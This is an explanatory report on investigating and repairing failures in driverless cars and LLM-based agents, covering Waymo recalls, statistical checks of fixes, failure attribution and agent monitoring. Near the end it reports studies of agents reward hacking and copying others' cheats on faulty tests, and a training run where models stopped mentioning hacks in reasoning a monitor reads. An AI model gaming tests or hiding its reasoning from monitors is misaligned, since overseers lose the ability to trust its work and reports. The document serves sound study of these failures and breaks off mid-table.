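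A technical explanation can also be correct but incomplete. Replay may prove that the poster caused the van to brake without showing why nobody had tested pictured signs or whether the company had ignored an earlier complaint. Classification schemes can hide such causes by allowing only one answer. On one dive, Sentry had trouble steering because a methane sensor attached to its recovery hook created uneven drag. The cause could be hardware, the person who chose where to put the sensor, or control software that couldn't compensate, but the language models had to choose one.

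One remedy is to look for several kinds of cause from the start. A risk assessment described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute covers hazards from a driverless car's design, its behaviour on the road and the way the company runs its fleet. In healthcare, researchers on the University of York's *Autonomous incidents* project are taking a similar approach. They are working with England's care regulator to develop a hypothetical case, such as an AI system that misses a diagnosis in many patients' scans. They map the technical, organisational and regulatory factors that could contribute, and plan to use the case to rehearse an investigation. They also want to define a "just culture", in which staff can report honest mistakes without fear of unfair punishment.

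An organisation may still be reluctant to blame its own decisions, which is a reason for independent investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which has investigated Waymo's school-bus incidents, is separate from the agency that regulates cars, so it can also examine whether the regulator contributed to a failure.

### Commercial secrecy

Companies rarely publish their incident logs. Feng and colleagues used simulated accidents partly because companies usually treat real accident data as proprietary. Gupta and colleagues tested their method on 1,500 dashcam videos from cars with human drivers because no public collection of failure logs from driverless cars was available.

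Companies sometimes disclose more when under pressure. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo published details of its AI design after its cars had been in several deadly incidents involving pets. Waymo's post explains how the company looks for bad driving, but includes no incident records that outsiders could analyse.

Outside auditors can examine confidential material without publishing it. According to CleanTechnica, the testing company TÜV SÜD spent several days observing Waymo's remote-assistance operation and concluded that the operation followed industry best practice. Such an audit can establish whether a company has sound procedures, but other companies learn little from it about specific failures.

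A shared incident format could help with that. The van's operator could publish the failure profile entry and a simulated version of the scene while keeping its software and camera recordings private. Other companies could then test their own vehicles against the same poster in simulation.

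## Repairing a failure and checking that the repair worked

Engineers who know why a failure happens still have to stop it from happening again. A software change can leave the failure in place, or remove it and disturb something that used to work. A careful repair has six steps:

1. The operator restricts service at once, so that the system stops meeting the triggering condition.
2. Engineers find the cause, or causes, by replaying the incident and searching for similar ones.
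3. They change the software, or the maps and staff procedures around it.
4. They test whether the change prevents the failure, then rerun older tests to find out what else it has altered.
5. The operator installs the change on part of the fleet and continues only if the results are good.
6. The operator keeps counting failures until there is enough exposure to tell whether the failure mode has gone.

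Waymo's recalls show these steps in practice. In the United States, a company recalls vehicles by formally notifying the regulator that they have a safety defect and submitting a plan to fix it. Because Waymo owns its cars and can fix many defects with new software, it may have installed the fix across its whole fleet before it files the notice.

### Restricting service first

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo told NHTSA that on the same day it restricted its service at times and in places where its cars were more likely to meet flooded high-speed roads. Four days later, the company's Safety Board decided to issue a recall. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall notice on May 6.

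The company could act within hours because it didn't have to diagnose the failure before imposing a restriction. Its staff only had to identify the weather and roads that made such an encounter likely. But a restriction doesn't make the car better at handling a flood. If a water main bursts on a dry day, a weather limit won't keep the car away, and it may again slow down without stopping.

A restriction also needs a boundary that the operator can recognise in advance. Freeways are easy to exclude, whereas school buses can stop on almost any street, though mostly at predictable hours. After Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, authorities in Texas asked the company to suspend service in school districts. Waymo publicly declined on December 5, 2025, because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal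 school bus passing* (2025).

The whole fleet had been running the fix for only 18 days by then. Austin's school district had also counted five incidents after Waymo said it had updated the software, as Wessling (2025) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*. The update reached the cars gradually, and some may still have had the old software, so those five incidents don't prove that the fix had failed. An investigator would need to know which version each car was running at the time. NHTSA asked Waymo for this information in a letter that month, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

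### The school-bus repair

The school-bus failure began with an update released on August 20, 2025, which changed the cars' predictions of what other road users would do. After the update, an older feature that keeps cars from blocking buses sometimes made a waiting car drive on.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the bus retracted its stop arm. On the same day in Atlanta, a car stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to students getting off. A media report about the Atlanta car led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17.

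Waymo gave NHTSA this account of what it did next. In October, engineers studying why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often identified the behaviour and wrote a fix. On October 30, an internal Field Safety Committee decided to release the fix without waiting for the next regular update. Waymo validated it and installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. On December 2, Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall after reviewing the risk and how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

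Waymo found the first known event through its own monitoring and needed eight weeks from that event to update every car. The fix changed the cars' priorities so that they should no longer put clearing the way above staying still for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm.

The same release contained other improvements to how cars behave around stopped school buses. Bundling the changes made sense for safety, but it makes the fix harder to evaluate. If incidents became rarer afterwards, evaluators could not tell from the count alone which change was responsible.

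### What a staged release can reveal

Waymo installed the new software in steps. A staged release limits the harm from a bad update, since only some of the cars have it at first. It also allows a fair comparison, because cars with the old and new versions are on the road in the same weeks, weather and school term. The comparison works best if the operator chooses the first cars at random. If they all serve one suburb, the effects of driving in that suburb will look like effects of the new software.

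However, the early stages rarely provide enough driving to confirm that an uncommon failure is gone. The 12 citations that Waymo reported for the school-bus behaviour came between September 25 and November 14. The fleet drove two million miles a week, so it received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If the fleet switched to the new software at a steady pace over the 12 days, the updated cars drove about 1.7 million miles in that time. At the old rate, they would have received one or two citations. Even if the fix had done nothing, they would have had about a one-in-four chance of receiving none.

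By the rule of three, the operator would need about 3.6 million miles without a citation to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. The whole fleet could drive that far in under two weeks, but a tenth of the fleet would need 18 weeks, so a small first stage is mainly useful for catching an update that causes frequent new failures, such as needless braking every thousand miles.

The operator can learn faster from events that are more common than citations. Field monitoring can record every encounter with a stopped school bus, including those in which the car moved forward slightly and stopped again. If the whole fleet has 5,000 encounters a week, even a tenth of it would supply 500 a week.

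### Most incidents came after the fix, but how many should have?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school-bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

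This is weaker evidence that the fix failed than it seems, because the cars probably drove around eight times as far after the fix as before it. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fleet had fully switched to the new software. Almost 51 weeks then passed before NHTSA opened the query, and over that time the fleet's weekly mileage grew from about two million to more than four million. If the failure rate had not changed, about 89% of the incidents would have come after the fix.

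"Most" could mean 60% or 95%. If the mileage ratio is eight, a share of 60% after the fix would mean that the incident rate fell by 81%, while a share of 95% would mean that it more than doubled. The public can't work out which is closer to the truth because NHTSA marked the total count as confidential, as the blog Bot Mutiny noted in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

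Someone who has the counts and the exposure can use a conditional binomial test. Suppose there were a events during exposure A before the fix and b events during exposure B after it. If the failure rate did not change, each of the n = a + b events had the same chance of falling in the earlier period:

s = A / (A + B)

The probability that a or more of the n events would fall in the earlier period by chance is then

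P = sum over k from a to n of C(n, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of n. The test is "conditional" because it takes the total number of events as given. The operator therefore doesn't need to know the true failure rate, only how the exposure divides between the two periods. A small P is evidence that the rate fell.

Here is an invented example:

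| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 12 | 20 |
| Miles driven (millions) | 20 | 150 |
| Events per million miles | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Events expected if the rate had not changed | 3.8 | 28.2 |

The event rate fell by 78% after the fix (95% interval 50% to 90%), even though 20 of the 32 events came after it. Chance is a very poor explanation for there being as many as 12 events before the fix (P = 0.00016, or about 1 in 6,000).

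### How the test can mislead

Miles may be the wrong measure of exposure, because Waymo's cars drove with the August release mainly during the school term, while the year after the fix included a summer holiday. Suppose 60 million of the 150 million later miles in the example fell in school holidays, when the cars met hardly any school buses. If only the other 90 million miles count, the fall in the rate shrinks from 78% to 63% and P rises to about 0.008, which is still good evidence of an improvement, but weaker. Counting encounters with stopped school buses instead of miles avoids the problem, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every car.

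People may also report more incidents once a problem is in the news. If witnesses reported half of the incidents before the fix and nearly all afterwards, the true fall in incidents is larger than the measured one. Cameras on school buses reduce this bias, provided the number of buses with cameras stays the same.

Averaging the rate over the whole period after a fix can also make the fix look effective when a later update caused the improvement. Suppose all 20 events after the fix in the example happened in the first 40 million miles, followed by 110 million miles without any. The rate just after the fix was then 0.5 per million miles, and chance could easily explain the small drop from 0.6 before it. Something else must have ended the failures later on.

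This possibility matters in the real case. According to Bot Mutiny, Waymo says that it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. Incidents may have continued without leading to citations. If they did stop in March, that is good news about the current software, but it is weak evidence about whether the November 2025 fix worked.

The operator can reduce this confusion by splitting the later period by software version and deciding in advance how much exposure each comparison needs. The operator can also run a CUSUM test alongside these comparisons to detect any new rise in the failure rate.

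### Why any recurrence still matters

Comparing rates is not enough here, because Waymo presented its remedy as a way to end the behaviour, and the law requires drivers to stop for a school bus every time. In the invented example, a 78% improvement still leaves 20 illegal passes, any of which could have injured a child. A regulator has good reason to ask about each of them, regardless of the overall rate.

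A recurrence can also disprove a specific claim about a repair. Waymo told NHTSA that, with the fix, the software would not prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. Because this claim describes how the car makes a decision, a single updated car that passed a bus to clear the way would disprove it, even if the overall rate of passing buses had fallen by 99%. An updated car that passed a bus for a different reason would not disprove it.

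An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, two months after the fix, appears to be of this other kind. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

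The November fix could not have prevented this on its own, because a human assistant gave the car the wrong answer. But the software also contributed, because the car needed help on a clear, dry morning when the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and it then accepted the wrong answer. Waymo could show assistants better images, require a second opinion before a car passes a bus, or have the car stay stopped whenever its own cameras detect a stop arm.

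The same failure mode therefore has at least two causes. Engineers need to know which one led to an incident, because adjusting the car's priorities won't correct a mistake in remote assistance. Reuters reports that NHTSA's query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening the query doesn't mean that the agency has found the remedy inadequate.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin, so human drivers break this law too. The Safety Board was right to consider that comparison, because it helps to judge how dangerous Waymo's cars are overall, but it is irrelevant to whether the repair worked.

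An operator can use the change in the failure rate to decide whether to keep an update, but has to explain the remaining failures to decide whether the repair is finished.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had more trouble with roadworks on freeways. NHTSA has the company's account of the events up to July 2026. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) cover the later ones.

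| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them. |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
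| June 8 | The Safety Board decides to conduct a recall. |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs new software. Freeway service begins to resume on June 25. |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280. |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo then pauses freeway rides in all its markets. |
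| November 19 | Waymo files two more recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes. |

The first repair addressed only part of the problem. In Phoenix, the cars had missed signs for planned closures, so better information about closures was a sensible response. In the Bay Area, the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone or to give it enough weight, and better closure information would not necessarily correct either mistake.

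The June remedy was broader. Waymo gave NHTSA only a general description when it filed the recall on June 17, but added details on July 2. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one. Slowing down could reduce the harm even when the other two changes failed. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

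Freeway service resumed nine days after the first cars got the update. Any restriction makes a repair harder to check, because a fleet that stays off freeways collects no evidence about whether it can now drive on them safely. The operator has to get that evidence from simulation, test tracks and cars with a safety driver. Waymo is now testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel while the public service is suspended.

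California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded in November that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite the company's corrective actions and restrictions, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt and no car crashed on Route 101. The events may be rare compared with the number of freeway trips, but they show that the June remedy did not end the behaviour.

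Waymo's new recall came after its cars entered closed lanes 11 times, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). Waymo attributes these entries to unusual circumstances and reports no collisions or injuries. It has no final remedy yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways.

The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. Each recall covers the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars, as Rivers (2026) notes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

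It would be wrong to count each car separately in a binomial test of these events, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same cones. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area, and the three cars on Route 101 entered the same closure. The 13 events of April and May happened on only three days, so they provide much less information than 13 independent failures would.

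A better measure is the share of closures that at least one car entered, out of all the closures the fleet passed. Suppose cars entered 3 of 300 closures before the remedy and 3 of 900 after it. The rate fell by two-thirds, but cars entered only six closures in total, so chance could easily explain the change (P = 0.17).

Clustering also lets the operator prevent later failures by responding to the first. If the first car to enter a closure triggers an immediate block on that stretch of road, the cars behind it can take another route. The operator can do this within minutes, without knowing why the first car went in.

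### Where the new failures came from

In the school-bus case, an update created a failure mode. The failure appeared when the new prediction method began giving the old feature different predictions about the bus, although neither the method nor the feature was obviously dangerous by itself.

The freeway case probably started differently, without any new code. The June recall covers every version of the driving system since March 2022, which suggests that the weakness was old. But Waymo began to offer public rides on freeways only in November 2025, according to Paoletto. More freeway trips meant more encounters with roadworks, so the old weakness could begin to cause incidents.

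In both cases, two reasonable goals conflicted. At the school bus, the car had to stay still but also avoid blocking other vehicles. On the freeway, it had to stay out of the closed lane but also avoid other hazards. Each repair gave more weight to the goal the car had failed to meet, which can cause the opposite failure. A car that is now more likely to stay stopped for a school bus might also be slower to make way for a fire engine. A car that slows down whenever it might be in a construction zone may slow down on an open freeway, where the driver behind doesn't expect it.

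### What regression testing would have needed

In regression testing, engineers rerun tests that an earlier version passed, to check whether a change has broken anything. Waymo would have needed tests with several specific features to catch the school-bus failure before the August release.

The tests had to cover the whole driving system because the trouble arose in another part of the software that used the new method's predictions. Testing only the prediction method might have shown that it predicted other vehicles' movements more accurately than the old one. Before changing a component, engineers can list every feature that uses its output and test those features too.

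Each test also had to continue until the bus turned off its lights and retracted its stop arm. In several of the known incidents, the car stopped or slowed down correctly and then drove on, so a test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have recorded a success.

The tests needed variety because whether a car seems to be in the way depends on its position. The Atlanta car came from a side street on the bus's right, while the Austin car was facing the bus on a wide road. If an update causes a failure in one of every 200 encounters, engineers need about 600 suitably varied encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

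Engineers can find such a problem with fewer tests if they also compare the software's internal decisions. They could replay 1,000 recorded encounters with stopped school buses through the old and new versions, and count how often each version decides that the car is blocking the bus. If the number rises from 2 to 40, they should investigate, even if the car never moves in the replays. Recorded traffic works well here because the car is supposed to stay where it is, so the recording remains realistic until the software makes a mistake.

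Regression tests could not have caught the first freeway failures if no earlier version had handled those closures correctly. Before expanding its freeway service, Waymo needed new test scenarios with closed ramps, gaps between cones, and another hazard next to the closure. After June, the test library for every later release needed to include each of the 13 known events, with variations in cone spacing, signs, lighting and surrounding traffic. Even then, a November closure that looked unlike any of these could have caused a failure that no test in the library would have revealed.

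The longer engineers test a fix, the longer the old failure continues. Waymo began installing the school-bus fix six days after deciding to release it. At a rate of 12 citations in about seven weeks, each extra week of testing would have meant one or two more citations, and probably other illegal passes that nobody reported. If Waymo had kept its cars away from school buses during those weeks, for example by pausing service near schools when buses were running, it could have tested for longer without risking more illegal passes.

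## Monitoring AI agents that act through software

The operator of a repaired driverless car can check whether the repair worked by counting failures per mile or per school bus encountered. The right unit is less obvious for a software agent built on a language model, because its tasks may have little in common and may take anywhere from a minute to a day. Agents that work together can also pick up faulty behavior from one another, which cars on the road don't do.

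### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. A program around it turns it into an agent by running a loop:

1. The program gives the model its instructions, the task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a payment system.
2. The model plans and chooses an action, which usually means naming a tool and the inputs for it.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads.
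4. The model chooses its next action, and the loop continues until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads an invoice, looks up the supplier in a database, finds an open order and schedules the payment. In one run, two suppliers have similar names, and the agent picks the wrong one at step 3. The remaining steps work normally, and at step 12 the agent sends the money to the wrong company. Nobody notices until the right supplier complains six weeks later.

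A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails. An agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and the effects of a bad early decision may appear only many steps later.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways agents differ from the software testers are used to. Runs from the same starting point can differ because the model's output is partly random and a tool may be unavailable. Goals such as "escalate appropriately" are hard to turn into a specification. An agent's behaviour can also drift as its memory fills up and the work around it changes. Of the 262 papers on validating agents that the researchers reviewed, 105 dealt mainly with how agents behave in evaluations, and only 14 with whether such results stay valid over time.

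Software agents have no standard measure of exposure like miles driven, so the operator has to choose one for each failure mode. Suppose an agent that pays invoices handles 1,000 a week, 50 of them from new suppliers, and pays two of those 50 into the wrong account. The failure rate is 0.2% for all invoices but 4% for invoices from new suppliers. If the number from new suppliers rises to 200 a week, the agent will make about eight such errors a week without having got any worse. The rate for new suppliers would stay at 4%, which makes it the better measure.

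### Recording each step and checking actions

To reconstruct a run, the operator needs a record of every step: the model version, the text the model received, the tool it called, the inputs, the result and any human approval. The record should include the content of web pages, not just their addresses, because pages change. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), annotators studying failed runs had to revisit the websites to work out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

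The program that runs the tools can also check each action before carrying it out. For the invoice agent, it could require that every payment goes to a supplier in the database, that an open order exists, and that a person approves anything above €5,000. An invoice can usually wait an hour for approval, whereas a car moving at 20 metres per second leaves no time for a person to approve each action.

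These three rules would not have stopped the wrong payment if the other supplier also had an open order and the amount was small. A rule that compares the bank account on the invoice with the one in the database would have caught it. The company can add that rule after the first such failure, but it can't write rules in advance for every mistake an agent might make with an open-ended task.

*CatchBench* (2026) separates checks made before, during and after a run. It scores predictions made during a run under a limit on false alarms, which matters because most alarms are false when failures are rare. Many other data sets of agent failures contain only failed runs, so a method can do well on them without being able to tell a failing run from a successful one.

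### Grading samples of completed work

Since rules miss some failures, the operator also needs to grade a random sample of finished tasks. If a reviewer checks 300 invoices and finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

Human reviewers are slow, so many operators have another language model do the grading. This model makes mistakes too. Suppose it detects 80% of failures (D) but also fails 5% of correct work (F), and the true failure rate is 2%. It will then report a failure rate of 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.5%, more than three times the true figure. The operator can correct for this:

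true failure rate = (reported rate − F) / (D − F) = (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%

The correction depends heavily on F. An operator who believed F was 6% would calculate a failure rate of only 0.7%. People therefore have to regrade part of the sample, including work that the grading model passed, and repeat this whenever the agent or the grading model changes.

### Repeating the same task

Sampling finished work doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. To measure this, testers run each task several times. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is

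0.9⁸ = 0.43

An agent that sounds reliable would therefore fail at least once in eight runs more often than not. But a 90% average can also come from an agent that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others. These three invented agents all have the same average:

| Agent | Success rate on each task | Eight successes in a row on one randomly chosen task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every task | 43% |
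| B | 100% on four-fifths of tasks, 50% on the rest | 80% |
| C | 100% on nine-tenths of tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% |

The three agents are equally good for a user who brings eight different tasks chosen at random, with each having a 43% chance of completing all eight. They differ for a user who repeats one task, and they need different remedies. If a check can detect failed runs, letting agent A retry a failed task once raises its success rate to 99%. Retrying doesn't help agent C, but its failures are easier to study and repair because engineers can reproduce them every time. The small model in the chemical pipeline resembled agent C, since all its failures came from three substances on which it never succeeded.

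Testers usually have only a few runs of each task. If c of n runs succeeded, they can estimate the chance of k successes in a row by the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, this gives 9/45, or 20%. That is well below the 43% from raising 90% to the eighth power, because one task with ten runs provides little information. Averaged over many tasks, the estimate is correct even when some tasks are much harder than others. Raising the overall success rate to the eighth power would give 43% for all three agents in the table.

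### Taxonomies of agent failures

Several research groups have read records of failed runs to build lists of failure modes. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* summarizes two studies of single agents. One examined 120 runs and found agents that reasoned incoherently, ignored what their tools returned, or repeated the same action. The other examined about 10,000 runs and found that a badly specified plan did more damage than having no plan.

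The best-known list of failure modes for teams of agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It has 14 modes in three groups, covering how people set up the system, how the agents work together and how they check the result. Examples include disobeying the task specification, failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input and losing the conversation history. Three annotators independently labelled 15 runs and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. This shows that trained people can apply the definitions consistently, but 15 runs are too few to test each of the 14 modes. The researchers then used a language model to label more runs, and the data set now covers more than 1,600.

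The systems used to develop the MAST failure taxonomy shared a coordinator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that belong to different owners and keep their information private. Some of its failure modes have no counterpart in MAST, such as agents never discovering that another agent has a capability the team needs. Because these agents never share a conversation history, three MAST modes, including the loss of that history, don't occur. When a company changes how its agents connect, part of its failure profile can therefore become obsolete.

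*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run, since failures often have interacting causes, and proposes using the labels for early warning. But it examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer. If agents also ignore each other in many successful runs, most alarms for that behaviour would be false.

Published lists of failure types are a useful starting point, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that teams derive their first taxonomy from runs of their own system. For the invoice agent, "confuses suppliers with similar names" is a more useful entry than "ignores tool feedback" because it includes a triggering condition that engineers can test.

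### Locating the responsible agent and step

When a run fails, engineers want to know which step to fix. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against blaming the last visible error. In the invoice example, that error would be the payment at step 12.

Zhang and colleagues instead look for the decisive error. An agent's mistake is decisive if correcting that action, and adjusting the later steps to follow from it, would have turned a failed run into a successful one. If a run has several decisive errors, they choose the earliest. In the invoice example, that is the database lookup at step 3.

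They applied this definition to 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes each, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers, which they settled by discussion. Nobody reran the tasks with the mistake corrected, so the labels are expert judgements.

The researchers then had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, find the agent and the step in three ways. These are averages over both types of system they tested, with and without access to the correct answer to the task:

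| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole record at once was the best way to identify the agent responsible for a failure, but it was worse than guessing at identifying the decisive step. Accuracy also fell as records got longer, and all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps in runs of 93 to 130 steps.

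Later methods do better. *FALAT* (2026) searches through the dependencies between steps. On the same data set, it found the step containing the mistake in 46% of failures from automatically generated systems, whose runs have at most ten steps, and in 29% of failures from a hand-built system with much longer runs. In the longer runs, it came within five steps of the mistake 53% of the time. That can save an engineer a lot of reading, but it isn't accurate enough to trigger an automatic repair.

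*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently better at attributing failures, and that on the longer runs, commercial models were only modestly better than much smaller open ones.

Labelling by hand is so slow that researchers have also created failures artificially. Who&When Pro, a successor to the 2025 data set, contains 12,326 runs in which its developers inserted an error at a known step. Xu and Gao (2026) showed in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that these insertions can leave traces. For two of the systems in the data set, a simple word-based classifier found 95% to 100% of the errors, even though it looked at each step in isolation and so could not check whether a step contradicted an earlier one. On one of these systems, GPT-4.1 found 58.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.2%.

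In that system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%. These models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, so their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

Another data set, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with mistakes that agents made on their own:

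| Method | All errors found | Natural errors found | Inserted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using a small model's internal features | 62% | 31% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61% | 55% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 55% | 48% |
| Word-based classifier, current step only | 50% | 20% | 66% |

An operator who chose by overall score would pick the first method, which finds fewer than a third of natural errors. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 55 natural errors, and they came from different kinds of task than many of the inserted ones. Still, an operator should test any such tool on real failures from its own system before relying on it.

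Even an inaccurate method can help when the operator combines many results. In Zhang and colleagues' hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures, so a team could use any of them to decide which agent to improve first.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The failures above arose within the run itself, but reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, can also pass from one agent to another. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, and Vaid counted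 writing code to pass it as cheating.

When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted submission that cheated, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The effect varied between models. With one accepted cheat in the record, 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9% without one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

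Tests of single agents miss this failure mode because they cover only one context. In the failure-rate formula, 7% and 94% are both values of q_v(c) for the same software version, in contexts that differ only in what the agent has read. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work.

Detecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a way to pass the test, so an operator should consider removing rejected cheats from the shared record.

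Warnings from other agents reduced the copying of cheats, but less so when the record labelled a cheat as accepted. After a teammate named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for a cheat labelled as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

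The habit of cheating carried over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Of the new agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Starting each task in a new conversation may therefore be an easy precaution.

These experiments show that failures in a team of agents may not be independent. If one cheat leads to 50 others, counting all 51 as separate failures will greatly overstate the evidence. The operator can recognise such a chain only if the log includes what each agent read before it acted. The experiments don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every problem had a test that honest code could not pass.

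### When training makes a signal less informative

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search this text for signs of reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally also applied to the written reasoning. Three things changed during training:

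- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that go along with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. An operator who counted hacking terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

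Training reinforces any behavior that reduces the penalty, so penalizing a model's reasoning can teach it either to take fewer shortcuts or to write about them less. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions when the grader could see the reasoning. The evidence comes from one small run, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

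The same can happen with any score that engineers use for both training and monitoring. If the company retrains its invoice agent to raise its scores from the grading model, the scores may improve only because the agent writes more convincing payment summaries. The company should keep some checks out of training, such as a monthly comparison of payments with suppliers' own accounts.

### Six kinds of monitoring

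In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an overview of the field under the number AI 800-4. Its authors, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants. They sort monitoring into six categories, shown here with questions for the invoice agent:

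| Category | Question for the invoice agent | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still pay the right suppliers? | Detecting gradual decline; too few reliable correct answers to compare with |
| Operational | Are the model, database and payment system available? | Logs scattered across many systems |
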